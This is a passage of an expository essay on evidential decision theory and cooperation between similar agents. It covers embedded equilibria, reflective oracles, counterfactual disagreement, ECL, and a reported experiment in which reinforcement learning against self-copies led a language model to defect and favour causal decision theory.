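3. **The prediction for each act.** A copy will match whatever the agent does. An independent player who has defected three times will cooperate now with probability 0.26. So P(C | C) = 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.26 ≈ 0.66, and P(C | D) = 0.46 × 0.26 ≈ 0.12.
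4. **The choice.** Leaving out the extra point, cooperating is worth 0.32 and defecting 0.24, so the agent cooperates.

The other agent makes the same calculation and cooperates too. The earlier rounds went differently because the agents had less evidence that they were copies:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability of a copy | P(C \| C) / P(C \| D) | EDT: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|---|
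| 0 | 0.20 | 0.56 / 0.36 | 0.12 / 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.28 | 0.19 / 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.66 / 0.12 | 0.32 / 0.24 |

In this example, d is the probability that the other player is a copy. It jumps to 0.82 after the first round of mutual cooperation, and the agents cooperate from then on.

In the crowd example, d fell as the agent watched other people choose, because it learned how often they cooperate. Here the agent also learns whether its partner shares its policy, which increases d. The increase depends on the assumption that policies are deterministic, which rules out random errors that one agent makes independently of the other.

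The same two copies never cooperate if they start with too low a probability, α, of facing a copy. Meulemans and colleagues show that the agents eventually cooperate when α is above m/(1 + m) and otherwise always defect, where m is the probability that a policy from the pool defects forever against a defector. In the example m is 0.1, so the threshold is about 0.09. With α = 0.05, the probability each agent assigns to facing a copy rises only towards 0.34, because two independent players who always defect would produce the same record.

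The agent also doesn't need to know its choice before making it. In the fourth round, it has only a 26% chance of cooperating according to its model, but it cooperates. It chooses using the model's predictions of what would follow each act and ignores the prediction of the act itself. After cooperating for several rounds, it expects to cooperate. So its beliefs about itself come from its record and its prior over policies, not from working out in advance what EDT will recommend.

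### Subjective and shared standards

Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium by two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is best by EDT, given that agent's own beliefs.
- Each agent's probabilities for everything that it will do and observe are the true ones.

In the approximate version, called an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, an agent's probability for any event may be wrong by up to ε, but its policy must still be exactly optimal given its beliefs.

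The true probabilities don't determine what would follow an act that an agent never performs. Each agent gets its beliefs about such an act by taking a limit of beliefs that give every act positive probability, much as in a dependency equilibrium, and two agents may reach different beliefs.

An embedded equilibrium includes a distribution q over the worlds that nature or a designer allows, such as worlds in which all players have the same program. Every agent uses the true conditional probabilities for acts it sometimes performs, and takes the probabilities for acts it never performs from the same q. Suppose that both players in a one-shot donation game are certain to cooperate, and that under q a defector's partner also defects 95% of the time. Defecting would then be worth 0.1 and cooperating 1, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If q instead holds the partner's act fixed,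 defecting would be worth 2, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is an embedded equilibrium for some q of this second kind.

All embedded equilibria are also subjective ones. The reverse is false, since some subjective embedded equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium produces.

### The convergence theorem

The main theorem is about a game repeated forever, in which each agent sees everyone's acts and knows its own payoffs. It assumes that:

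- each agent always follows a policy that is best by EDT, given its beliefs
- each agent's prior has a grain of uncertainty
- each agent's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the true world, including the agents in it.

Then for any ε > 0, there is a time after which the agents' policies and beliefs for the rest of the game form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε. If all the agents also start with the same prior, their behaviour comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

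The most important assumption is the grain of truth, which means that the agent's prior gives some weight to the true world. If that weight is w, the agent gives every possible history at least w times its true probability, so its predictions can't keep being badly wrong. A standard result limits its total expected prediction error, over the whole future, to log₂(1/w) bits. For a weight of one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits.

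The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In the copy dilemma, α = 0.2 leads to lasting cooperation and α = 0.05 to lasting defection, and the agents' forecasts of each other become accurate in both cases. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agents have true beliefs about acts they have stopped trying. This matters more when agents have private observations or don't know how the world rewards them. In those cases, the agents converge only to a correlated version of the subjective equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs.

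In that more general setting, agents can also come to cooperate because they are mistaken about causation. Suppose an ordinary Bayesian agent gives probability α to an environment that copies its acts. Two such agents start to cooperate under the same condition on α as before, but each thinks that its cooperation causes the other's. An observer could not tell from their behaviour alone which kind of reasoning they use. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a world with two identical agents is a simple hypothesis, whereas an environment that copies acts seems contrived.

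### Why the true world is hard to include

The copy dilemma easily meets the grain-of-truth condition because the agents either defect forever or defect for a while and then cooperate forever, and the pool contains all such policies. In most games, however, the best policy given an agent's beliefs is more complicated than the policies those beliefs cover.

Suppose Ann and Bob repeatedly play Matching Pennies, in which Ann wins if their choices match and Bob wins if they differ. Ann thinks Bob either always plays heads or always plays tails. After the first round she thinks she knows which, so her best policy is to repeat Bob's last choice. Bob can foresee this only if his hypotheses include that policy. If they do, his best reply is to switch every round, which Ann considers impossible. She could add switching to her hypotheses, but that would change her best policy, and Bob's hypotheses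 might not include the new one.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised this problem in 1993, when they proved that ordinary Bayesian agents with a grain of truth approach a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. A solution needs a set of hypotheses that contains the best policies of the agents who use it. The set of all computable environments is too small. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, uses roughly that set, but no program can carry out AIXI's own calculation, so its hypotheses leave out any world that contains a second AIXI.

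### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, replaced the simulation with an oracle, an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. A program asks the oracle whether some program M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. For any M that is sure to finish and return 0 or 1, the oracle's answers follow these rules:

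- If M returns 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

A halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that consult it. Allowing the oracle to randomise removes this limit, and Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists.

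Their example is a program that asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes, but then the program would never return 1. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no, but then the program would always return 1. The only consistent value is x = 1/2. If the threshold were 0.7 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time.

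A program that obeys the oracle has too many solutions. If it returns 1 after a yes and 0 after a no, x can be 0, 1/2 or 1. The rules allow the oracle to give a definite yes or a definite no, since either answer would come true.

Fallenstein and colleagues designed agents that in effect ask a shared oracle which of two acts has better consequences, given what everyone else will do. They proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium and that, for every Nash equilibrium, some oracle leads the agents to play it. In the High–Low game, one oracle makes both players choose High and another makes both choose Low. The players coordinate because they consult the same oracle, whose answers determine which equilibrium they play. But these agents follow CDT, so they defect in the donation game whichever oracle they consult.

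*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) applied the oracle to learning agents. The agents' hypotheses are the environments that programs with access to the oracle can generate. A Bayesian agent that considers all of these is itself such a program, so an environment containing other Bayesian agents of equal power is one of its hypotheses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extended the method to an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Meulemans and colleagues extended it to agents whose beliefs about themselves and their surroundings are linked. This link allows the agents' acts to be evidence about others.

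They also construct a second kind of oracle, which answers questions about the agents' own prediction model. A reflective oracle treats a program that never finishes as though it had produced some arbitrary output, and this distorts the predictions. The new oracle leaves such programs out, but it requires all the agents to share one prior and lets them plan only approximately.

### Whether simple worlds contain similar agents

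The outcome of the copy dilemma depends on α, so the agent needs a reason for its choice of α. Meulemans and colleagues use Ray Solomonoff's prior, which formalizes Occam's razor. It gives a world weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that world. If an agent takes 100 bits to describe, the description of a world with two copies of it includes those bits only once. Describing a world with two unrelated agents of the same complexity takes about 100 more bits, so that world gets only about 2^(−100) times the weight.

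They prove that under any prior of this kind, an agent's policy and its environment are not independent, and that the link between them can be arbitrarily strong. They measure the link by the logarithm of how many times more probable the pair is than it would be under independence. In the copy dilemma with α = 0.2, if a policy makes up a thousandth of the pool, the probability that both players follow it is about 0.0002. Under independence it would be one in a million, so the link is about 7.6 bits. They also prove that an agent that keeps such links predicts at least as well, on average over the worlds in its own prior, as one that ignores them.

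The difference in length doesn't imply a large α, though Meulemans and colleagues suggest that Occam's razor favours one. There are about 2^100 possible agents of 100 bits, so worlds with unrelated agents can together have most of the weight even though each has very little. The value of α depends on how many bits it takes to specify that the second agent is the same as the first. If that takes three bits more than specifying that a new description follows, copies get only about a ninth of the weight, which is barely above the threshold of 0.09 in the example. The threshold could also be higher, because always defecting is a very simple policy. If it made up a quarter of the pool, α would have to exceed 0.2.

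A varied history can make up for a small α. Suppose two agents have given the same answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, and an unrelated agent would have been equally likely to answer each one either way. The odds that the two share a policy then rise by a factor of about a million. Agreement on questions with one right answer is much weaker evidence, since any two competent agents would agree.

All these lengths also depend on the programming language of the descriptions. The theorem holds for every language, but the strength of dependence in a particular game and the agent's choice can differ between languages.

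### From the ideal agent to a practical one

No computer could run the agents in these theorems, because they need an oracle and their hypotheses include worlds that no ordinary program can produce. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program could revise its answers until they were right, but there might never be a way to tell that this had happened. The agents must also all use the same oracle, so they already agree in part before they interact.

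Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart to their theory in AI models that predict acts and observations as a single sequence. Such a model avoids an endless regress because it predicts without simulating anyone. But it learns by adjusting gradually to batches of past data, and nobody has shown that this approximates Bayesian updating from a simplicity prior. A practical agent would probably also lack a grain of truth, and it is an open question how much of the theory would then hold.

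Limited planning causes another problem. The agent in the copy dilemma ignored its prediction of its own act, but an agent can save computation by planning only a few steps ahead and relying on its self-prediction for everything after that. Suppose such an agent can earn 5 by paying 1 today and 1 tomorrow. If it plans one step ahead and thinks there is a 1% chance that it would make the second payment, it values making the first at −1 + 0.01 × 4 = −0.96 and doesn't pay. Tomorrow it would pay 1 to get 5, but it never reaches that choice, so it never learns that its prediction was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with any fixed planning horizon can get stuck in a similar way under some simplicity priors, even when they have a grain of truth.

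## Two agents who disagree about what their choices show

Two agents can predict everything that happens equally well and still disagree about what would have followed from an act that neither performed. Martín Soto illustrates this with two capable programs, Alice and Bob, who face a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. If they tried to simulate each other, neither simulation would finish, so each relies on rules of thumb learned from predicting other programs. Alice considers making a commitment that might lead to cooperation, but her rules suggest that Bob would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob's rules suggest that he would have reciprocated. They fail to cooperate, and neither learns anything that counts against its predictions.

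Suppose the game is the donation game with c = 1 and b = 2, and the commitment is to cooperate. If Alice doesn't commit, she defects.

| | Alice's beliefs | Bob's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Alice commits | 1% | 1% |
| Bob cooperates if she doesn't commit | 5% | 5% |
| Bob cooperates if she commits | 20% | 90% |
| Bob cooperates overall | 5.15% | 5.85% |
| Value to Alice: commit / don't commit | −0.6 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.1 |

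Their overall forecasts of Bob differ by less than one percentage point, and unless Alice commits, nothing that happens can favour one set of beliefs over the other. But Alice would commit if she had Bob's beliefs. If Bob is right about himself, her caution leaves her 0.7 worse off and him 1.15 worse off.

### Predictions that nobody can check

A conditional prediction is like a bet that the bookmaker cancels if the condition isn't met. Alice's prediction about how Bob would respond to a commitment is never settled, because she never commits. Her record as a forecaster would be just as good if she believed something different, yet this belief determines what she does. Soto calls such beliefs subjective, partly because they depend on what an agent has observed, as all beliefs do, but also because most of them have no outcome to check them against. Learning may therefore do little to shape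 them.

The same is true of much simpler predictions. In the story *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a robot takes an hour to deliver a pizza, and the customer sues because another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot claims to believe that the other route would have taken six hours. Because the robot didn't take that route, no delivery time can refute its claim.

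If Alice and Bob are programs, it is unclear whether there is a fact about what Bob would do if Alice's program output something else. Its output is a mathematical fact, and Soto compares the question to asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would still be true if a digit of π were different. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that such questions are not well posed. This is an objection to functional decision theory (FDT), which needs answers to them because it tells an agent to choose as though it controlled the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. EDT needs only conditional probabilities, which an agent can have as long as it is unsure what it will do, but this doesn't make them any easier to correct.

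More experience may not help. Soto discusses logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements by combining the bets of many simple rules. With some starting rules, two such reasoners can keep failing to cooperate forever, even as their beliefs about actual mathematics become arbitrarily accurate.

The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which an agent occasionally performs an act it thinks is bad. If Alice sometimes commits at random, she will find out how Bob responds, and the two may start to cooperate. But exploration harms the agent when the act really is bad, and it is slow when the agent explores rarely. At a rate of 1%, Alice needs 2,000 rounds on average to see 20 responses. A random defection can also disrupt existing cooperation if it leads the other player to defect.

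Exploration also helps less when the players merely resemble each other and don't respond to each other's acts. If each explores independently, it learns no more about its reasoned choices from its random acts than from the private slips discussed earlier. Exploration therefore works best for questions like Alice's, where Bob sees the commitment and reacts to it.

### Whether capable reasoners would agree

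Alice and Bob could try to talk. Suppose Alice says, "If you say coconut, I will cooperate." Bob now knows that Alice's program produces this sentence in this situation. To decide whether to say "coconut", he still has to predict what her program would do if he did, and his rules of thumb may lead him to expect it to defect. People can use such sentences because they have learned a language together and have similar brains. Two programs with different histories might not have enough in common. Alice could also try to reason about Bob's rules of thumb instead of relying on her own, but that requires another conditional prediction, about how Bob would react to her commitment, and they may disagree about that too.

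Soto argues for convergence by suggesting that a fairly small set of methods might be the most efficient way to predict programs up to some level of complexity. Any capable reasoner would then find these methods, and reasoners that used them would also agree about acts they don't take. It also seems that nearly any successful learner would acquire some of the relevant beliefs, such as the belief that a near-copy will do the same as oneself. And groups whose members can coordinate may be more likely to survive.

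Against this, Soto points out that the number of conditional questions may grow exponentially as programs become more complex, while the number of observations may not. Evidence would then support a shrinking share of an agent's beliefs about acts it doesn't take. Selection for coordination also acts mainly on agents that meet, and what they learn may not carry over to agents that never interact. Soto is mildly optimistic overall. He gives a 20% chance that superintelligent agents would fail to coordinate for this reason if coordination were their only aim, though he calls the intuition behind his optimism unjustified.

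### A ring of three agents

Agents can also cooperate when their influence on each other is unequal. Finnveden says that Alice has "acausal influence" over Bob if she thinks he is more likely to act analogously given that she acts. This is the strength of dependence d as Alice sees it, and involves no causation.

If Alice and Bob share a single joint probability distribution, Bob's act is evidence about Alice's whenever hers is evidence about his, so the influence can't run in only one direction. One-way influence requires different information or different priors. Finnveden describes people in a circle who can each pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right, after learning whether that person paid. Because each person already knows a good deal about the choice on their right, their own choice adds little evidence about that one, but it is still evidence about the choice on their left.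 If Soto is right, differences in priors could produce the same pattern, with no observation that would remove it.

In Finnveden's main example, Alice can influence Bob, Bob can influence Carol, and Carol can influence Alice. The value of d is 0.5 in each of these directions and 0 in the opposite ones. Each person has two buttons, and pressing one costs $1 and sends $3 to one of the other two.

It might seem that Alice should help Bob, since he is the one she can influence. But the analogous act for Bob is to help Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice, so she loses $1. If she instead sends the money to Carol, who can influence her, the analogous act for Bob is to send money to Alice. This is worth

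0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50.

So each agent helps the one who can influence it. If all three do this, each pays $1 and receives $3.

Finnveden then lets the agents investigate. For $0.10, an agent can press a button that reveals whether Alice's influence over Bob is total or zero. The two possibilities are equally likely. Similar buttons reveal whether Bob can influence Carol and whether Carol can influence Alice, and the three facts are independent. Alice chooses a complete policy, and Bob's analogous policy is the same rule applied from his place in the ring.

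| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Help Carol only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Help Carol only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

The second policy fails because Bob would also check his own influence. Alice would gain only if she could influence Bob and Bob could influence Carol, which has a probability of one quarter. Under the third policy, Bob checks whether Alice can influence him. He finds that she can in exactly the cases where her choice is evidence about his, so she saves money without losing any help. Alice should therefore investigate who can influence her and has no reason to investigate whom she can influence, a conclusion Finnveden finds "quite wild".

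When influence is mutual, the advice is closer to common sense. Suppose two players can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and d is 0.5 if some fact holds and 0.1 if it doesn't. If both think the fact is 50% likely, always paying is worth −$0.10. Checking first and paying only if the fact holds is worth $0.25, minus the cost of checking.

Disagreement about the fact can even be profitable. If Alice thinks it is 10% likely while Bob still thinks it is 50% likely, paying only when it holds is worth $0.05 to her. If Bob pays only when it doesn't hold, and Alice only when it does, the arrangement is worth $0.17 to her and still $0.25 to him. In effect, they are betting on the fact. Finnveden notes that this requires each to keep its view despite knowing that the other disagrees, which agents with the same prior wouldn't do.

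### Which evidence preserves influence

Some evidence makes influence disappear. If Alice takes her own choice as given when she asks whether Carol can influence her, the answer is always no, because nothing Carol does can be further evidence about a choice that is already known. Finnveden proves that other evidence may raise or lower influence but leaves its average unchanged. Let x and y be Carol's two acts, let x′ be the act of Alice's that corresponds to x, and let e be the result of some investigation. If Carol thinks each result is equally likely whichever act she chooses, then

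Σ P(e) × [P(x′ | x, e) − P(x′ | y, e)] = P(x′ | x) − P(x′ | y),

where the sum runs over the possible results. The right-hand side is Carol's influence before the investigation, and the left-hand side is its average afterwards. Each button in the ring meets the condition, since it turns an influence of 0.5 into either 1 or 0 with equal probability.

Watching what other people choose doesn't meet the condition. In the earlier crowd example with a uniform prior, watching one other player lowers d from 1/3 to 1/4, whatever that player does. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability 2/3 if the agent cooperates and 1/3 if the agent defects. Finnveden excludes such observations by assumption. An agent can therefore learn how others reason without expecting to lose influence, as long as what it learns doesn't depend on what it is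 about to do.

### The successor an evidential agent would build

Learning something changes an agent slightly, so other agents may resemble it more or less than they did before. Finnveden asks whether an EDT agent would want its successor to act on their resemblance to the agent before it learned or after.

Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which each player can pay $1 to send the other $10. One program always defects. The other is an updateless version of EDT, which chooses the act with the highest expected utility according to its builder's prior. Alice is sure that her updateless program would act like Bob's, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy his. But she thinks her choice of program is no evidence about what Bob or either program will do.

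The updateless program would assign a value of −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4 to cooperating and about $0 to defecting, so it would cooperate. But Alice expects Bob's updateless program to cooperate if he deploys it, so she expects about $5 from his side whichever program she chooses. Deploying the updateless program would leave her with $4 and deploying the one that defects would leave her with $5, so she chooses the one that defects.

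So the program would have good evidential reasons to cooperate, but Alice doesn't share them. Finnveden suspects that this generalises, and that an EDT agent would want its successor to help those whose choices were correlated with the parent's decision, regardless of the successor's own correlations. The successor should also seek evidence about who could have influenced the parent, without counting the parent's actual choice as evidence. The result depends on the absence of prediction, because the updateless program would be a much better choice if Alice and Bob could see which programs were deployed.

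An ordinary EDT agent that can't bind its later self has a harder problem, because the later self will act on its own correlations. Evidence that bears only on the present agent's correlations would go unused, and evidence that bears only on the later self's correlations might lead the later self to help agents whom the present agent has no reason to help. The present agent is therefore interested mainly in evidence that bears on both.

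### Good twins and evil twins

Soto gives an example in which research destroys the resemblance it was meant to measure. The example starts from the evidentialist's wager, an argument by William MacAskill and colleagues. As *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* explains, someone unsure whether EDT or CDT is right should consider how much is at stake under each. If EDT is right, one choice is evidence about the choices of many similar agents, so far more is at stake than if CDT is right, and following EDT may make sense even if it is probably wrong.

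Soto objected that the similar agents might include "evil twins", who reason exactly as we do but want the opposite. If we take one box in a Newcomb problem where the boxes contain cures for a disease, both our good twins and our evil twins will do the same, which helps the good twins further our values and the evil twins work against them. If the two kinds seem equally common, the effects cancel and the stakes under EDT are no higher than under CDT.

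An evidentialist could reply that we should find out which kind is more common. Suppose there are 60 agents of one kind and 40 of the other, and each one-boxer produces one unit of value for its own side and takes one from the other side. Before anyone investigates, all 100 agents choose alike. If they all take one box, the majority gains 20 units and the minority loses 20. A member of the minority who somehow knew this, and whose choice still matched everyone else's, would take both boxes, since everyone else would then do the same.

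But when all the agents investigate, each learns whether it is in the majority or the minority. The two groups now have different evidence and different reasons, so a choice by one group is no longer evidence about the other. Each agent needs to consider only its own group, and everyone takes one box. The minority would have done better if nobody had investigated. Even slight evidence has this effect if the agents' resemblance was perfect before, because the two groups draw opposite conclusions from it.

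Finnveden's proof doesn't rule this out. It concerns the influence of the agent as it was before the investigation, whereas the twins choose as they are afterward. Soto suspects that an agent at exactly 50–50 would have as much to lose as to gain from investigating. He later accepted a simpler answer to his original objection, which is that good twins are probably much more common. Similar evolutionary pressures may produce similar values, for example, and it is hard to see what would produce many minds with our reasoning and the opposite aims.

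### Paying not to know

David Lewis charged that EDT recommends "managing the news", like an ostrich with its head in the sand. The earlier example of an agent who would pay about $165,667 not to learn what a Newcomb predictor had observed seems to support him. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, regard such cases as weak evidence for the charge. An agent that pays to keep a Newcomb box closed prevents its later self from taking both boxes, so the payment at least affects a decision.

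They offer a case in which it affects nothing important. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red 90% of the time on tails and 10% of the time on heads, and green otherwise. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure any later light is red too. The captors then erase his memory, so he doesn't know which round he is in. He is certain he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

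If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, some red lights appear only because he paid, so red is weaker evidence of tails. Over the two rounds, he should expect 1.89 red lights if the coin landed tails and 0.29 if it landed heads, so the chance of torture given a red light is 1.89 / 2.18, or about 87%. An EDT agent who dreads torture enough will pay for this reduction, although the coin has already landed and paying cannot change it.

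On some views of how to reason about one's place in time, John's probability would be the same whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore add a second coin that makes one of the lights bright and the other dim, so he never has the same experience twice. All the major views then give the figures above. The tickle defence doesn't help the evidentialist either, because the strength of the evidence depends on what John actually does, whatever he knows about his motives. An evidentialist also can't defend paying by its results, since people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and end up poorer.

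The usual reply to the ostrich charge is conservation of expected evidence. An agent's present probability for a state must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after looking, so it can't expect looking to bring bad news on balance. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance of some suffering with a value of −10. If she knew about it, she could reduce it by 4, but doing so would itself have a value of −1. Not looking has an expected value of −5, and looking has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10 + 4 − 1) = −3.5, so an EDT agent looks.

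This reply also explains what goes wrong for John. Before the first light, his chance of torture is 50% whether or not he plans to pay. Paying would make each red light less alarming, but he would see more of them. An EDT agent that could choose its policy at this point would keep its money. But once John has seen a red light, he is no longer averaging over the lights he might have seen, and conservation doesn't stop him from paying. It doesn't remove the Newcomb problem either, because it guarantees only that the agent's beliefs will be right on average, not that its later self will choose as it would now want. The reply defends EDT against the general charge that it avoids bad news, but it doesn't resolve cases where learning changes what the agent will do or where the agent can tamper with a signal it has already received.

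### Whether the reasoning can guide action

These problems matter most for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), where agents can never meet to compare their beliefs. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL should affect what humans and early AI systems do, and thinks it probably shouldn't affect what advanced superintelligences do either. DiGiovanni also sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

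The earlier example with ten million extra cooperators shows why this would matter. Those with other values each add one unit to the agent's values, and those who share its values each give one up. Ten equally common sets of values give the first row below, but the result depends on the mix:

| Share of extra cooperators with other values | Net effect on the agent's values |
|---|---|
| 90% | +8 million |
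| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | −8 million |

If most of the agents who decide the way this agent does also share its values, its generosity is mainly evidence that they are giving their resources away too. It would do better to pursue its own values and expect them to do the same.

One reason to expect this pattern is that agents who reason alike often do so because they share an origin. An earlier critic of ECL argued in 2023 that the experiences, genes or architecture that make two agents decide alike probably also shape their values. After lunch, Alice is much more likely to decide as she did before lunch than as a distant stranger who accepts the same decision theory would. The critic also thought that such resemblance is fragile, since even a change of mood could change how Alice assesses her connection to others.

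How much resemblance remains also depends on what an agent takes into account. *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* describes an agent asking what to expect given that it goes through the process of deciding on an act, and given everything else it knows, including its own reasoning about the decision. As with the tickle defence, an agent that has already accounted for its reasoning may learn little more about others from the decision itself.

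The defenders' replies in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* predate DiGiovanni's essay but address some of the same doubts. Oesterheld, for example, argues that small influences on many agents add up. This answers the worry that each correlation is weak, but not the worry about values. If the extra cooperators mostly share the agent's values, a larger universe only increases the agent's loss.

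A better reply is that agents in very different situations could all make the same abstract commitment, to benefit the combined values of everyone they cooperate with in this way. They would need to be in similar positions when deciding whether to commit, but they wouldn't need similar options. Even a narrow group of correlated agents might have values representative of a much larger group, such as all civilisations that evolved. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* similarly tries to work out which acts count as analogous when two groups face very different decisions, and when both would gain from a deal. But a commitment to share benefits an agent only if it is evidence that agents with other values make such commitments too, and DiGiovanni's model gives a reason to doubt that it is.

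Defenders also reply that ignoring ECL does not remove uncertainty about distant effects, because if our choices are evidence about what happens elsewhere, they are evidence whether or not we think about it. They accept that cooperative acts are hard to identify, and mention unpublished work arguing that differences between agents' options make ECL irrelevant, but they think such problems reduce its importance without eliminating it. They cite Finnveden's estimate that ECL makes the case for working on AI systems that benefit other values 1.5 to 10 times as strong. They also cite Oesterheld's estimate that acting on ECL is worth as much to his values as multiplying his resources, and those of similar agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5.

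These estimates assume substantial correlation between agents with different values. Evidence about how minds develop could make that assumption more or less plausible, but distant agents will never report what they did. Someone could keep giving resources away because they greatly overestimate the correlation, or keep refusing a good bargain because they underestimate it, and never discover the mistake.

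## A language model trained against copies of itself

Alice and Bob could never observe what would have followed from an act they didn't perform. A language model that plays against a copy of itself is in a similar position, but training can change its choice by rewarding some acts more than others. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, from August 2026, describes training Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The model learned to defect and became more likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory.

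### The training

The experimenters used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the better attempts more likely. Each of the 32 prompts set up a single game between the model and another instance with the same weights and prompt. In one, two stalls at a fair each decide whether to keep the standard price or cut it. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. No prompt used words such as "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

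Half of the prompts use the payoffs of the donation game with c = 1 and b = 2. In the other half, a lone defector gets 10 instead of 2.

At each of 70 steps, the model made 16 attempts at every prompt. Each attempt's score was the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15. The update made attempts that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and the rest less likely.

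### Why the training favours defection

Suppose a share p of a large group cooperates, and a lone defector gets 2. The scores are:

Cooperator: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Defector: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

Average: p × (2p − 1) + (1 − p) × 2p = p

So a cooperator's score differs from the average by p − 1, and a defector's by p.

| Share that cooperates | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Average | Cooperator / defector relative to average |
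|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 / +0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 / +0.5 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 / +0.1 |

Cooperators score below the average unless everyone cooperates, in which case all the scores are equal and the update changes nothing. But cooperation is not stable, because if the model cooperates 99% of the time on some prompt, about 15% of its groups of 16 will contain at least one defector, and the update will then make defection more likely. A rare cooperator among defectors scores far below the average, so the update makes cooperation rarer still.

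The average score is p, so it falls as the model learns to defect. One reader thought this meant that the training algorithm was broken. The reply was that the trained model does score better than the original against any fixed opponent. If an attempt cooperates with probability p and the copies cooperate with probability q, its expected score is

2q − p.

With q fixed, the score rises as p falls. Both the training and CDT compare options this way. But the copies have the same weights, so q always equals p. The score is then equal to p, and it is highest when they all cooperate. Each update lowers p as though q would stay fixed, but q then falls too.

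Training would favour defection even without subtracting the group's average, because defectors would still outscore cooperators by a point. The updates would only be noisier. If each attempt instead received both players' total score, training would favour cooperation, because a cooperator loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, which always adds 1 to the total.

The result also depends on whether the copies share their randomness. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that copies that did so would always choose the same act and would therefore not learn to defect. Whether slips were private or shared made the same difference in the earlier example.

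### What an evidential agent would do

An evidential agent doesn't hold its copies' choices fixed. If it conditions on its whole policy, it sets q equal to p and always cooperates when a lone defector gets 2. If it conditions only on its act, its choice depends on how well it knows its own policy. The copies all cooperate at the same rate, but each samples its words independently. A copy is therefore like another player from a crowd with an unknown rate of cooperation, and the formula for the strength of dependence d is the same. The experimenters discuss four possible beliefs about that rate:

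| Belief about its own rate of cooperation | d | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Either 0% or 100% | 1 | Cooperate |
| Beta with α = β = 0.5, which favours extreme rates | 0.5 | Indifferent |
| Every rate equally likely | 0.33 | Defect |
| The rate is known exactly | 0 | Defect |

A model that had measured its own cooperation rate would have an evidential reason to defect. But it may not be able to find that rate by introspection, just as most people couldn't say how often they play paper in rock-paper-scissors.

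When a lone defector gets 10, and the copy is equally likely to match either act, EDT recommends cooperating only if a match is more than 92% likely, compared with 75% in the other prompts. The copies also score higher on average if they sometimes defect. If they all cooperate with probability p, their average score is 9p − 8p², which is highest, at about 2.5 points, when p is 9/16. If they always cooperate, they get 1 point each.

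This affects a remedy the experimenters suggest, which is to train the model to choose the policy it would want every copy to follow. They say such a model would always cooperate, so training would have no defections to reinforce. That is true for the 16 prompts where a lone defector gets 2, but in the others the best shared policy includes some defection. The experimenters recognise this problem for a payoff of 4, where the best shared rate of cooperation is 75%. A model that can't randomise reliably would drift towards always defecting, so the experimenters suggest giving it an external source of random numbers.

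### Learners in environments that predict them

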